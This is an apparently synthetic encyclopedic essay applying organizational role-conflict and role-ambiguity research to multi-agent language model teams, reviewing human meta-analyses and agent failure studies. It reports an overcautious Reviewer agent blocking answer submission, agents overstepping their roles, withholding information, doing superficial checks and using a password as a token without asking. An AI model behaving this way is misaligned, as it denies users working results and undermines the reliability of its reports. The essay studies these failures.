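# Role ambiguity and role conflict in multi-agent language model systems

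## What roles are, in organizations and in language model systems

A multi-agent language model system is a set of agents that exchange messages or files to complete one task. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with written instructions, a record of its conversation and usually some tools, such as a file editor or a command line. Developers often give each agent a role, which is the set of duties, powers and limits that go with its place in the team. They tend to borrow role names from offices, such as planner, programmer and reviewer.

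Teams of language model agents often fail in ways familiar from offices. Two agents do the same work, no agent does a necessary part of it, or the reviewer rewrites the program it should judge. Organizational researchers have studied similar problems among people since the 1960s as role ambiguity and role conflict. Role ambiguity is missing or unclear information about what a role requires. Role conflict is a set of demands that one role holder cannot fully meet. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to agents. The comparison helps explain the failures only if a role in an agent team is enough like a role in an office, and if the failures come from the roles rather than from weak models, lost messages or poor checking.

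### One task through a pipeline

Suppose a user asks a three-agent team for a small program that reads a spreadsheet of expenses and prints a total for each month. The planner has no tools. It gets the request and its standing instructions, and writes a short list of steps. The programmer gets the plan, can edit files and run commands, and writes the program. The reviewer can read the files but not change them, and it either approves the program or sends back comments. The agents pass work to one another as messages or files. If the user mentioned that the dates put the day before the month, and the planner left that out of the plan, the programmer doesn't receive that information. The run ends when the reviewer approves the program or the team reaches its limit on rounds.

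*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete design of this type. The tasks are mathematics and science problems, so an Executor replaces the programmer. The Planner must break the problem down and must not compute or state a final answer. The Executor carries out the plan and gives an answer, and the Reviewer criticizes the answer and decides whether the team submits it. All three can read the problem and the shared message history. They act in a fixed order, and a run has at most six cycles through all three.

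An approved answer goes to an outside evaluator, a language model that has the reference answer. The evaluator returns either a pass, which ends the run, or a fail with a hint that all three agents see during the next cycle. If the Reviewer withholds approval, the agents begin another cycle without outside feedback. In addition to its duty to review answers, the Reviewer therefore has the power to decide whether the team gets that feedback, and this power matters a good deal.

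### How a role reaches its holder

Robert Kahn and colleagues gave the classic account of roles at work in *Organizational Stress* (1964). They built it around the role episode, which La France (1996) describes in *Formalization as a Mediator of Hierarchical Level, Role Conflict, and Role Ambiguity*. An episode involves the holder of a position and the people who have expectations about what the holder should do. Kahn and colleagues call these people role senders, and they are most often supervisors. The expectations they communicate are the sent role. The holder takes in some version of it, the received role, and acts on that. The organization, the holder's traits and the relations between the people involved all affect the exchange. The senders also judge the holder by their expectations, as Lee (1977) noted in *Conflict and Ambiguity in the Role of the Academic Library Director*, which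 applied the model to twenty library directors.

An agent has role senders too: the developer who wrote its standing instructions, the user, and any other agent that sends it requests. In larger teams, one of these senders is often an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and assigns the parts. The sent role is what the senders wrote. The received role is the model's interpretation of whatever part of that text is in its input when it acts. The agent's behavior appears in the trace, the full record of messages and actions in a run.

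The episode is useful here because a failure can occur at any of its steps. For example, if nobody in the expenses team ran the finished program, the developer may have expected the reviewer to run it but never written that down. The developer may also have written it down, only for the software to delete the instruction when it trimmed the start of a long conversation to save space. Or the model may have received the instruction and not followed it. The outcome is the same in all three cases, so a log that shows only the outcome cannot distinguish them.

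Kahn and colleagues would count the first two cases as role ambiguity, because they define it by whether the required information is available to the position, and they list poor communication among the causes. But the definition doesn't cover every lost message. When the planner drops the remark about dates, the programmer lacks a fact about the task, but its role is still clear.

### Ambiguity and the four kinds of conflict

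*Role Stress*, a 2022 research summary by Stepanek and Paul for the Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development (QIC-WD), describes ambiguity as a lack of information and conflict as too much contradictory information. Kahn and colleagues divided ambiguity by what the role holder is unsure of. A reviewer agent could be unsure of its responsibilities (correctness only, or style as well?), the behavior that would fulfill them (read the code, or run it?), whose expectations count when the planner and the user differ, or the consequences of its actions (does a rejection send the program back, or end the run?).

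They also described several kinds of role conflict, and later researchers usually work with four of them.

In intra-sender conflict, one sender makes incompatible demands. A developer might tell the reviewer in the same instructions to approve only code it has run and never to execute anything.

Inter-sender conflict arises when two senders disagree. Sixteen of the twenty library directors Lee interviewed said their most common such conflict was between faculty and students, who wanted more services, and the administration, which limited funding. A programmer agent faces this kind of conflict if the user asks for a one-line fix and the planner orders a rewrite.

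Inter-role conflict occurs when a person or agent holds two roles whose demands clash. Developers create it when they save money by making one agent both programmer and reviewer, which must then finish the program and also look for reasons to reject it.

Person–role conflict occurs when a role conflicts with the holder's own values or abilities. La France gives the example of a priest whose duties seem to contradict his religious morals, and QIC-WD includes demands that exceed a worker's training or resources. An agent's closest equivalent to values is the dispositions its model acquired in training. A model trained to avoid deception, for example, might be instructed to pose as a satisfied customer. Conflicts with ability are simpler and more common, as when a reviewer agent is instructed to run tests but has no command line.

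If this last kind, a clash between role and ability, includes every task that is too hard for the model, then no evidence could distinguish bad roles from a weak model. It seems better to reserve the term for demands that the role specification itself makes impossible to meet, such as a duty assigned without the tool it requires.

The four kinds are less distinct in practice than in theory. *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict* describes a questionnaire built on these four, but the answers of the 65 people in its pilot sorted into three interpretable dimensions. Ambiguity and conflict also overlap. *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985) puts the correlation between the two at 0.42 after correcting for measurement error and similar distortions. The programmer's case shows one reason for this overlap. If the instructions state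 that the user outranks the planner, the two requests still disagree, but the programmer knows which one to follow.

Kahn and colleagues also distinguished objective from subjective ambiguity and conflict. The objective kind is a verifiable fact about the messages people send, the subjective kind is what the role holder experiences, and either can occur without the other. Research on people has mostly measured the experience. Jackson and Schuler report that about 85% of the studies used a questionnaire from 1970 with items such as "I know what my responsibilities are". With agents, the objective kind can be inspected, since anyone with access can read every word that reached the model. The best-documented correlates of bad roles in people are strain, dissatisfaction and the urge to quit, which do not carry over to agents; the correlations with job performance are mostly weak. The part of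 the theory that applies to agents is the narrower, more mechanical claim that a role holder cannot reliably act on information it does not have, or satisfy two demands that exclude each other.

### Labels, duties and permissions

When developers say that an agent "has a role", they may mean any of three things. The first is a label or persona, such as "you are a senior code reviewer". The second is a list of duties and prohibitions. The third is a set of permissions that determines which tools the agent can call, which files it can change, who receives its messages, and whose approval ends the run. Together these make up the role specification, and frameworks differ in how much of it they let developers write down.

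If a role is only a label, such as "senior reviewer", the model has to infer nearly all of its duties. Listing the duties leaves less to infer but doesn't ensure that the model complies. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent as a language model, a written role description and a record of behavior. They call the limits set by role descriptions "soft" and say that these limits weaken over long exchanges. They define overstepping as behavior that crosses into the responsibilities in another agent's description. Their measure of "role clarity" compares agents' behavior with their role descriptions. It measures obedience, which is not the opposite of ambiguity in Kahn's sense, because an agent can disobey a clear instruction.

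Software can enforce a role's permissions. In one version of their team, Yang and colleagues replaced the instruction forbidding the Planner to state a final answer with a message format that had no field for one, and the share of Planners stating a final answer fell to zero. The Planner could still work the whole problem inside its plan, and a model acting as judge found no real division of labor in 7% to 19% of the opening cycles it examined. With this format, between 8% and 17% of runs never finished because the agents kept producing messages that the software rejected.

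A fourth sense of "role" causes confusion, because chat software also uses the word for the tag that marks each message's author, such as user or assistant. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts problems that developers reported and counts the two senses separately. Thirty problems concerned software that failed to assign or evaluate agents' roles correctly, and 6 concerned wrong tags in the stored history of otherwise correct runs. A wrong tag is a bookkeeping error that becomes a role problem only if a model later reads that history and treats its own words as someone else's.

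Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, calls fixed roles for agents an "anti-pattern" that copies human limits onto systems without those limits. A language model can switch from architect to analyst without the retraining a person would need. This is a good argument against treating role labels as a source of skill, particularly where the same model plays every role, but it is weaker against rules about who owns which piece of work. In Dochkina's results, the protocol with near-total autonomy scored worst, at 0.503 on a quality measure, against 0.724 in a pilot for a protocol that set bounds. Free switching may even make ownership harder to settle, since an agent that can do any job has no practical reason to leave another agent's work alone.

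### From unclear roles to failures

The most direct result of role ambiguity is duplicated work, where two or more agents do the same work without being asked to. If the planner is told to "make sure the approach works" and the programmer is told to "implement and test", both may write a working program. The instructions contain no errors or contradictions, but they don't specify who does what.

A responsibility gap is a necessary piece of work or decision that no agent treats as its own. It, too, usually arises from ambiguity, either because no role description mentions the work or because each one implies that another agent will handle it. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a formal definition that partly guards against this. It defines an agent organization as a set of roles, a model for each role, one coordination mechanism, and a letter for each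 role from the RACI chart, a management tool that marks who is Responsible, Accountable, Consulted or Informed. At most one role may be Accountable, which rules out two final owners but still allows none. The letters also apply to the team as a whole rather than to each task, so a team can meet the definition even if no agent is accountable for testing.

Overstepping, in which an agent does work that the specification gives to another agent, has more possible causes. The cause is ambiguity if the boundary appears only in the programmer's instructions and the reviewer never sees it. It is conflict if the reviewer is told both to leave the code alone and to make sure that a working program ships by the end of the run. But a model with strong habits from training may also overstep by fixing a bug despite clear and consistent instructions, and role theory can describe that failure but not explain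 it.

### What would show that roles caused a failure

An experiment can test whether the role specification affects the failure rate by changing only that specification and keeping the model, the number of agents, the budget of model calls, the checker and the task information the same. Supplying a missing instruction should reduce failures caused by ambiguity, but adding text may do nothing for failures caused by conflict, which call for removing one of the demands or stating which takes priority. Research on people hints at this difference. Jackson and Schuler found that formal written rules were associated with much less ambiguity (a corrected correlation of −0.49) but hardly less conflict (−0.11), although most of the studies they pooled collected data at a single point in time and cannot show cause.

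If replacing a model with a stronger one eliminates a failure, the cause could have been either a weak model or an ambiguous role. A capable model can guess a duty that its role description omits, much as an experienced employee would.

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test, deleting every role instruction and giving all three agents the same short prompt. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, with three different open-weight models, the share of opening cycles in which all three agents gave their own final answer rose from at most 12.0% to at least 84.6%. So the role text had been limiting duplicated work, although some of the rise must come from the replacement prompt, which asked every agent for its current best answer. The duplication did not reduce the accuracy of the first submitted answers, which was about the same without roles for two of the models and five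 percentage points higher for the third.

Such a test can easily mislead, as the results after a wrong first answer show. The evaluator's hints reached the agents through a slot in their role prompts, so deleting the prompts also deleted the hints. With Google's gemma-4 model, the team with roles eventually corrected 22.2% of its wrong first answers, while the team without them corrected only 5.1%. When the researchers put the hints into the role-free team's shared history, its figure rose to 60.9%, which showed that it had done worse because it lacked the hints, not because it lacked roles.

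The remaining gap, now in favor of the team without roles, came at least partly from the Reviewer's control over submission. The gemma-4 team with roles submitted 1.27 answers per failed run, against 3.20 for the team without, and it submitted nothing in 84 of its 316 failed runs. Yang and colleagues then kept the role prompts word for word but had the software submit an answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 problems, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. This was a single exploratory run with one model, and few real teams have an evaluator with access to the right answer. But the run changed little besides one workflow rule, which is close to what the test requires.

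In that team, the role specification caused the lost recoveries by giving an overcautious Reviewer the power to block submission. Neither role ambiguity nor role conflict describes this cause, because the Reviewer's role was not obviously ambiguous and was not contradictory. Its instructions specified when to approve, and the one clause that forbade approval, which applied right after a failed submission, accounted for only 19% of its refusals.

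## What studies of human workers found

Researchers who study office workers can seldom change one workflow rule and run the same team again, as Yang and colleagues did with agents. They mostly hand out questionnaires and compare the answers with some measure of job performance. The results from six decades of this work broadly agree, but they are weaker evidence about causes than one would expect from so many studies.

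### The questionnaire behind most of the results

The standard questionnaire, from *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations* (Rizzo, House and Lirtzman, 1970), has 14 statements that workers rate by how true they are of their own job. Six concern ambiguity, including one about knowing exactly what others expect. The other eight concern conflict, including incompatible requests from two or more people, work that one person will accept and another won't, and assignments that workers can complete only by getting around a rule. A shorter student version, McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, includes an ambiguity statement about knowing how the employer will evaluate the worker for a raise.

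Researchers have criticized the questionnaire's wording for decades. The ambiguity statements all describe a clear job, so their scores are reversed, while the conflict statements describe a troubled one. Someone who agrees with every statement therefore scores low on ambiguity and high on conflict, which can make the two look more separate than they are. Rizzo and colleagues had found two independent factors in managers' answers. In *Beyond Role Conflict and Ambiguity*, Padmanabhanunni and Pretorius (2024) gave the questionnaire to 355 South African schoolteachers and found that the best-fitting model had one general factor, role stress, which included both ambiguity and conflict.

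*An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales* found another problem in answers from 540 people in five samples: the wish to look good affected what they reported about ambiguity, but not about conflict. This makes sense, since admitting that you don't know your responsibilities is more embarrassing than complaining that your bosses contradict each other.

Some of the conflict statements are also only loosely about conflict. For example, a worker with one boss and one silly procedure could agree that they have to do things that "should be done differently". If the scale mixes real conflict with general complaints, it probably understates the effects of real conflict.

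### How closely roles and performance go together

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, and those on roles usually adjust the pooled correlation for the unreliability of questionnaires and performance ratings. An early one, *A meta-analysis of the correlates of role conflict and ambiguity* (Fisher and Gitelson, 1983), covered 43 studies and was inconclusive for many of the outcomes. *Work Role Ambiguity, Job Satisfaction, and Job Performance* (Abramis, 1994) pooled 39 studies and found that people with more ambiguous roles performed very slightly worse.

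Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, used more data and better estimates of how reliable performance ratings are. They found corrected correlations with job performance of −0.21 for role ambiguity and −0.07 for role conflict. Squaring these correlations shows that ambiguity is associated with about 4% of the variance in performance between workers, and conflict with about 0.5%.

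These shares are small, though 4% is not negligible. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.21 means that about 57 of every 100 workers with clearer roles than the median also perform above the median, compared with 43 of every 100 with less clear roles. For role conflict, the figures are 52 of every 100 workers with less conflict than the median and 48 of every 100 with more.

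*A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) pooled 169 samples with 35,265 employees and compared seven sources of stress. All seven were associated with worse performance on average, and the negative correlations were strongest for role ambiguity and situational constraints, such as missing tools or supplies. In its summary of the results, QIC-WD calls the relationship with performance moderate for ambiguity and modest for conflict. Studies that used the 1970 questionnaire found weaker correlations for both than studies that used other scales, so the standard figures may be somewhat low. Published and unpublished studies gave similar results, which makes publication bias a less likely explanation for the pattern.

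The largest pooled analysis so far, by Gargi Sawhney and colleagues in 2026, covers 515 studies and nearly 788,000 people. According to the newsletter Perspectives on Leadership, in *Not all workplace stress is created equal*, role ambiguity accounted for more than 80% of the explained variance in task performance, and role conflict and overload (too much work) accounted for the rest. The trade site HCAMag, in *Workload isn't the problem. This is the top workplace stressor*, made the much bigger claim that ambiguity accounted for 80.7% of "the decline in task performance". The newsletter's wording fits the earlier research far better. If the three stressors together explained 5% of the variance in performance, ambiguity's 80% share would be 4%, roughly what Tubre and Collins found for ambiguity alone.

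Role conflict was more strongly linked than role ambiguity to burnout and the intention to quit. It seems to harm how people feel about their jobs more than how well they do them.

### How firm is the ranking?

Every one of these comparisons puts ambiguity ahead of conflict. But Jackson and Schuler broke their corrected correlations down by how the original studies measured performance, and the gap between the two depends heavily on that choice:

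| Measure of performance | Ambiguity | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Objective records, such as sales | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Ratings by other people | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Workers' ratings of themselves | −0.37 | −0.03 |

The gap between ambiguity and conflict is widest where workers rate their own performance. People who want to look good tend to say that they understand their job and that they do it well, and research on the questionnaire found this bias only in the ambiguity answers. When a supervisor or colleague rated performance, ambiguity and conflict had nearly equal correlations with it. In objective records, ambiguity has the stronger correlation, but its −0.10 is not clearly different from zero, and the conflict figure rests on three samples. Tubre and Collins, with more data, likewise found that ambiguity's correlation varied with the source of the rating and the type of job, while conflict's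 stayed negligible. Ambiguity is therefore probably more strongly related to performance than conflict is, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

Some of the correlation between role ambiguity and poor performance may arise because poor results lead people to complain about unclear roles. Jackson and Schuler describe a 1975 experiment by Barry Staw in which researchers controlled the feedback people got about their performance. Those who thought they had done badly were more likely to call the situation ambiguous.

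*A Dynamic View of the Challenge-Hindrance Stressor Framework* (2024) pools diary studies, which follow workers from day to day so that researchers can compare a person's bad days with the same person's better ones. Hindrance stressors, a category that includes role ambiguity, role conflict and office politics, were again associated with worse task performance. This is evidence against the idea that the association exists only because gloomy people report bad roles and also work badly. It doesn't show whether the stressors or the worse performance came first on a given day.

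### Does conflict work through ambiguity?

Jackson and Schuler found a correlation of 0.42 between ambiguity and conflict, which may help explain why conflict's correlation with performance is so small. If conflict only accompanied ambiguity and had no effect of its own on performance, its expected correlation with performance would be 0.42 × −0.21, or about −0.09. Tubre and Collins found −0.07. The 0.42 and −0.21 come from different sets of studies, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that conflict has little separate effect.

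*Role conflict and performance* tested a version of this idea on 243 athletes from 30 club and university teams, in sports where players depend heavily on one another. The athletes named their four main roles and answered questions about conflict and about how clear their responsibilities were. Head coaches rated each athlete's performance so that the study didn't have to rely on self-ratings. Athletes who reported more conflict also reported more ambiguity, and those who reported more ambiguity got lower ratings. A midfielder whose coach and captain give opposite instructions is in the same position as the programmer who gets conflicting instructions from the user and the planner.

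However, the athletes reported conflict and ambiguity in the same questionnaire, so which came first is an assumption. The coaches also assigned many of the roles and then judged the players in them. A coach who explains roles badly and then gives the confused players low ratings would produce much the same data.

Experiments on teams are rarer. Jackson and Schuler describe one from 1957 in which E. E. Smith planted a silent member in groups playing twenty questions. These groups were less satisfied and performed worse than groups with no silent member, which Jackson and Schuler read as an effect of ambiguity. But a warning that the person was always quiet made no difference, although it should have reduced the ambiguity. A simpler explanation is that the silent member contributed nothing to the game. The same doubt applies to agent teams, where an agent that does no useful work can seem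 to be failing because its role is unclear.

Research on teams also includes a separate literature on conflict, meaning disagreement among members rather than incompatible demands on one member. *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction* pools such studies and finds that teams that disagreed more about the task performed worse, particularly on complex work. Agents that argue over a design may also perform worse, but that would not be evidence that their roles conflict.

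Most role research compares individuals, which limits its use for agent teams more than any statistical weakness does. Two analysts who unknowingly write the same report may each get an excellent rating. If nobody checks the figures because everyone thought someone else would, no individual's rating has to fall. Duplicated work and responsibility gaps are losses to the team, and a study that correlates each person's questionnaire answers with that person's performance will mostly miss them.

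### Why a bad role might lead to bad work

Jackson and Schuler give two explanations. The first is misdirected effort. Workers who don't know which actions count, or who face incompatible demands, will put effort into the wrong things or fail to meet some of the demands, however hard they try. The second is lost motivation. People work hard when they expect effort to bring success and success to bring a reward, and an unclear or impossible role weakens both expectations. Stress researchers add a third explanation, strain, which is the anxiety and exhaustion that build up under such conditions and use up energy.

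LePine, Podsakoff and LePine (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of the Challenge Stressor–Hindrance Stressor Framework*, pooled 101 samples to estimate how much hindrance stressors reduce performance through strain and how much through motivation. They separated hindrance stressors from challenge stressors, such as workload and time pressure, which people tend to see as chances to achieve something. With challenge stressors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in hindrance stressors was associated with a fall of 0.27 standard deviations in performance. Strain accounted for about 0.09 of this fall and motivation for about 0.07. Neither explained the remaining 0.10.

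That remainder would include most misdirected effort, along with anything else the studies didn't measure. The hindrance category also includes hassles, inadequate resources and office politics, so the split may be different for role ambiguity and role conflict alone. The paths also come mostly from one-time surveys, which don't track the order of events.

Misdirected effort is the only one of the three routes that can clearly carry over to agents, because it doesn't require feelings. For example, a reviewer agent that isn't told to run the program may spend its whole budget commenting on style.

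Strain has no established counterpart in language models. In people, it builds up over repeated exposure and drains a limited supply of energy. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, and a message in which an agent sounds frustrated is not evidence that any such supply has been drained. It is less clear whether motivation has a counterpart. An agent given two impossible demands may stop early, which would look like giving up, but it may have learned in training that stopping is a reasonable response to such a request. In that case, its training and instructions would explain the behavior without any need to assume a store of willpower.

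The absence of one or two of the three routes in agents doesn't show that bad roles hurt them less, because human workers also repair unclear roles. Jackson and Schuler found that people with longer tenure reported slightly less ambiguity (−0.16) but no less conflict (0.02), and that feedback from others went with much less ambiguity (−0.58). They suggest that people learn what others expect over time, or else leave. The human correlations therefore describe the ambiguity that remains after people have asked around, watched their colleagues and settled in. An agent that starts each run with no memory of the last one has none of that experience unless the developer supplies it. The human evidence can suggest the direction of an effect on agents, but I see no way to get its size from these figures.

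### When a duty belongs to everyone

Two well-known findings from social psychology concern shared tasks, and they are easy to confuse with role ambiguity.

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to act less often when others could act too. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiment, students heard another participant apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who believed they alone could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were also listening. The duty to help was clear in both groups, and only the number of people who seemed to share it differed.

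Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins showed it in 1979 by asking people to shout as loudly as they could. When people wrongly believed they were shouting in a group of six, they made only about three quarters as much noise as when they knew they were alone. Since there was no real group to coordinate, the loss had to come from reduced effort. In 1993, Steven Karau and Williams pooled 78 studies of loafing and found less of it when people believed that others could evaluate their individual contribution.

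Loafing depends on a wish to save effort, and nobody has established that agents have one. Diffusion of responsibility may partly carry over to agents, because some of it comes from inference. A bystander can reason that someone else has probably called for help already, and an agent that reads that its team includes a tester and two reviewers could reach a similar conclusion about a bug. Clearer wording should cure ambiguity, but it does not necessarily prevent diffusion. If all five agents on a team are clearly told to "report any security problem", each can still expect another to do it.

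### What to expect of agents

If role theory applies to agents at all, the ranking from human studies suggests that unclear or missing role information should on average harm a team more than contradictory role information, though a single contradiction can ruin a run. A likely exception is a duty assigned without the tool it requires. That counts here as role conflict, but Gilboa and colleagues would count the missing tool as a situational constraint, and constraints were among the most harmful stressors they examined. This kind of conflict could easily do as much damage as ambiguity.

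The sports-team account implies that when two demands conflict, a rule about which comes first should recover much of the lost performance, even if both demands stay in the instructions. If agents improve only when a developer deletes one of the demands, conflict is harming them directly and the account does not hold for agents.

A longer role description should reduce ambiguity, but it may create conflict when it contradicts habits the model acquired in training. Jackson and Schuler cite evidence that formal rules similarly increased role conflict among employees who already had professional norms.

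Unclear roles should also do more damage when agents depend on one another's work. Jackson and Schuler suspected that this was true of people, and the variation by job type that Tubre and Collins found is at least compatible with it. The agents' traces should show misdirected effort, such as two agents writing the same function or a reviewer editing comments in code that doesn't run. If agents with unclear roles simply do less work, misdirected effort is the wrong explanation.

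Finally, a duty that every agent shares should go undone more often as the team grows, even when each agent's instructions state it clearly, and less often when a single agent is named as its owner. These results would support diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. An experiment supporting role ambiguity would have to keep the number of owners fixed and change only how clearly the instructions describe the duty.

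## Failure taxonomies and how many failures they trace to roles

Researchers can find out how often roles cause failures in agent teams by reading the traces of failed runs and counting. Several groups have done this since 2025, each with its own taxonomy, or list of defined failure types. Role failures made up only 1.5% of the labeled failures in the best-known dataset and 3.8% of the problems in a study of developers' bug reports. But these percentages depend on how each group defined a role failure, and none of the groups counted unclear roles as a separate type.

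### Where the MAST labels come from

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known list of failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They applied it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are ready-made systems or toolkits for running agent teams. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company. In HyperAgent, a planner directs helpers that find, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one everyday service, such as email or a music player. AG2 is a general toolkit that the researchers used mainly for math problems, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose teams.

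To build the list, six experts read 150 traces from five of the frameworks. They started without categories, noted the kinds of misbehavior they saw, and stopped when further traces showed no new kinds. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and the reading took each expert over 20 hours. Three annotators then labeled traces independently, five at a time, for three rounds. After each round they discussed their disagreements and rewrote, merged or dropped definitions. Their final agreement was a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

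OpenAI's o1 model then labeled the full dataset. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77 with a few labeled examples in its instructions and 0.58 without them.

These figures are reassuring for the list as a whole but less so for its rare modes. The annotators who reached an agreement of 0.88 had spent three rounds settling the definitions among themselves, on only 15 traces. Human agreement was 0.79 on two frameworks not used to build the list. About 17% of the failures that o1 reported were ones the experts had not marked. If such errors were spread evenly across the 14 modes, each mode would gain about 1.2 percentage points, nearly the whole share of the one mode about roles.

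| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels | Might follow from unclear roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | yes |
| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% | yes |
| System design | Losing conversation history | 2.8% | |
| System design | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | yes |
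| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | |
| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | yes |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting off the task | 7.4% | |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information | 0.85% | |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% | |
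| Task verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% | yes |
| Task verification | Checking nothing, or only part | 8.2% | yes |
| Task verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% | |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of labels and not of runs. One run can have several labels.

### Somewhere between almost none and half

Only one of the 14 failure modes, disobeying the role specification, refers to roles. It applies when an agent departs from the responsibilities and limits of its role, possibly by behaving like another agent, so it covers overstepping. This mode makes up 1.5% of the labels.

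MAST's mode for disobeying a role specification doesn't cover role ambiguity, because an agent can only disobey an instruction that exists. If no agent runs an expenses program because the reviewer's instructions never mention running it, an annotator would find no disobedience to mark and would label the run as missing a check. Cemri and colleagues mention "inadequate definition" of roles when they describe their design category, but none of the five modes in that category covers it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "role unclarity" among MAST's design issues, which could mislead readers into thinking someone had measured it.

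A more generous count adds the five other modes marked in the table, which raises the share to 50.8%. Two agents may repeat a step because each treats it as its own job. A team may continue after finishing, or stop too early, because no role description specifies who declares the task done. An agent may guess when it should ask because its instructions don't name anyone to ask. A check may be skipped because no agent is assigned to it.

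That figure is an upper bound. It would be exact only if unclear or broken roles caused every failure in all six modes, and the published traces contradict this. AppWorld's service agents had instructions to ask the supervisor whenever they needed clarification, but in one run an agent used a password as an access token without asking. Many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, although their prompts called for thorough ones. A HyperAgent planner produced the same message twice, word for word, which looks more like the result of lost history or a weak model than of two agents taking on the same job.

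Other cases do fit role ambiguity. In one AG2 run, an assistant correctly replied that a math problem lacked a number it needed, and its partner kept repeating the same order to continue. The assistant's instructions told it to put the answer in a box but included no rule for problems without an answer, so it was unclear what counted as finishing. ChatDev's stopping rule has a similar gap. Two agents work on each subtask, and either can end the conversation by writing a set marker, but neither has to. With both frameworks running Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the annotator found agents that didn't know when to stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs but only 3 of 100 MetaGPT runs. The shared model can't explain that difference, though the frameworks also differ in many other ways.

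The upper bound also depends on which failure modes are counted. Unclear roles could lead agents to withhold information or ignore each other, and counting those two modes would raise the bound to about 54%. The 1.5% figure is not a lower bound, because a weak model may disobey a clear role. The MAST shares are therefore compatible with roles causing anywhere from almost none of the failures to about half.

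Even the published examples of role disobedience are debatable. HyperAgent's Navigator is supposed to find relevant code for the Planner. While investigating a bug in a plotting library, it also worked out a possible fix, but sent the Planner only the code. The annotators labeled this run as both role disobedience, for thinking about a fix, and information withholding, for not reporting it. But the Navigator's role called for sending only code, so reporting the fix would have avoided the second label while departing further from the role.

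Failure labels also appear in successful runs, so a label doesn't show that the behavior did any harm. In ChatDev, for example, incorrect verification appeared in 20% of successes and 25% of failures. Role disobedience did not appear at all in the ChatDev and MetaGPT runs that Cemri and colleagues sorted by outcome.

### The same roles with a weaker model

Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open-weight models, 100 times per combination. The two models were CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is newer and more than four times as large.

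| Model and framework | Runs with role disobedience | Failure labels of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B in ChatDev | 45 of 100 | 801 |
| CodeLlama-7B in MetaGPT | 12 of 100 | 580 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in ChatDev | 4 of 100 | 293 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in MetaGPT | 1 of 100 | 213 |

In ChatDev, role disobedience appeared in 45 runs with CodeLlama and 4 with the other model. The assigned roles were the same, so the difference must come from the models. CodeLlama did worse on almost everything, but role disobedience rose elevenfold while the total number of failure labels rose less than threefold. The framework also mattered, since role disobedience with CodeLlama was nearly four times as common in ChatDev as in MetaGPT.

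Those 45 runs also account for much of the overall figure of 1.5%. If the runs outside this table averaged two or three labels each, as AG2's roughly did, then one weak model in one framework accounts for more than half of the role disobedience in MAST's dataset. Even the stronger models in the dataset, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are far behind current ones, so plain disobedience is probably rarer today. Ambiguity isn't necessarily rarer, because even a strong model can only guess at an unwritten duty.

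### Two attempts to repair ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues then tried to fix ChatDev without changing the model. They tested three versions on 32 small programming tasks, such as a two-player chess game and a body mass index calculator. The original succeeded on 8 tasks (25.0%), a version with new role prompts on 11 (34.4%), and a version with a new workflow on 13 (40.6%).

Gains this small could be due to chance. If the new prompts had no effect and chance alone changed the outcome on three tasks, all three would change from failure to success one time in eight. For five tasks, the probability is one in 32. Both figures assume that no task changed from success to failure, and if any did, chance is a more likely explanation. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, the success rate rose only from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and to 91.5% with the new workflow.

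The old prompts are a good example of role ambiguity. The reviewer's prompt listed fixing bugs as one of the reviewer's abilities, though this is also the programmer's job. The prompts for the programmer, reviewer, tester and chief technology officer (CTO) all ended with the same instruction to write a response that solves the request. The new prompts tell the reviewer to identify issues and suggest improvements, and they tell most agents whom they report to. They also give the chief executive the authority to end conversations, because the chief product officer had been ending them too early. Someone applying role theory would recommend much the same changes.

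But the new tester prompt also demanded checks of edge cases and warned against "generic and superficial cases". These instructions on how to verify a program well could have produced all three extra successes even if clearer roles had no effect. Cemri and colleagues at one point attribute the gain to "improving agent role specifications alone", but their prompts don't support that claim.

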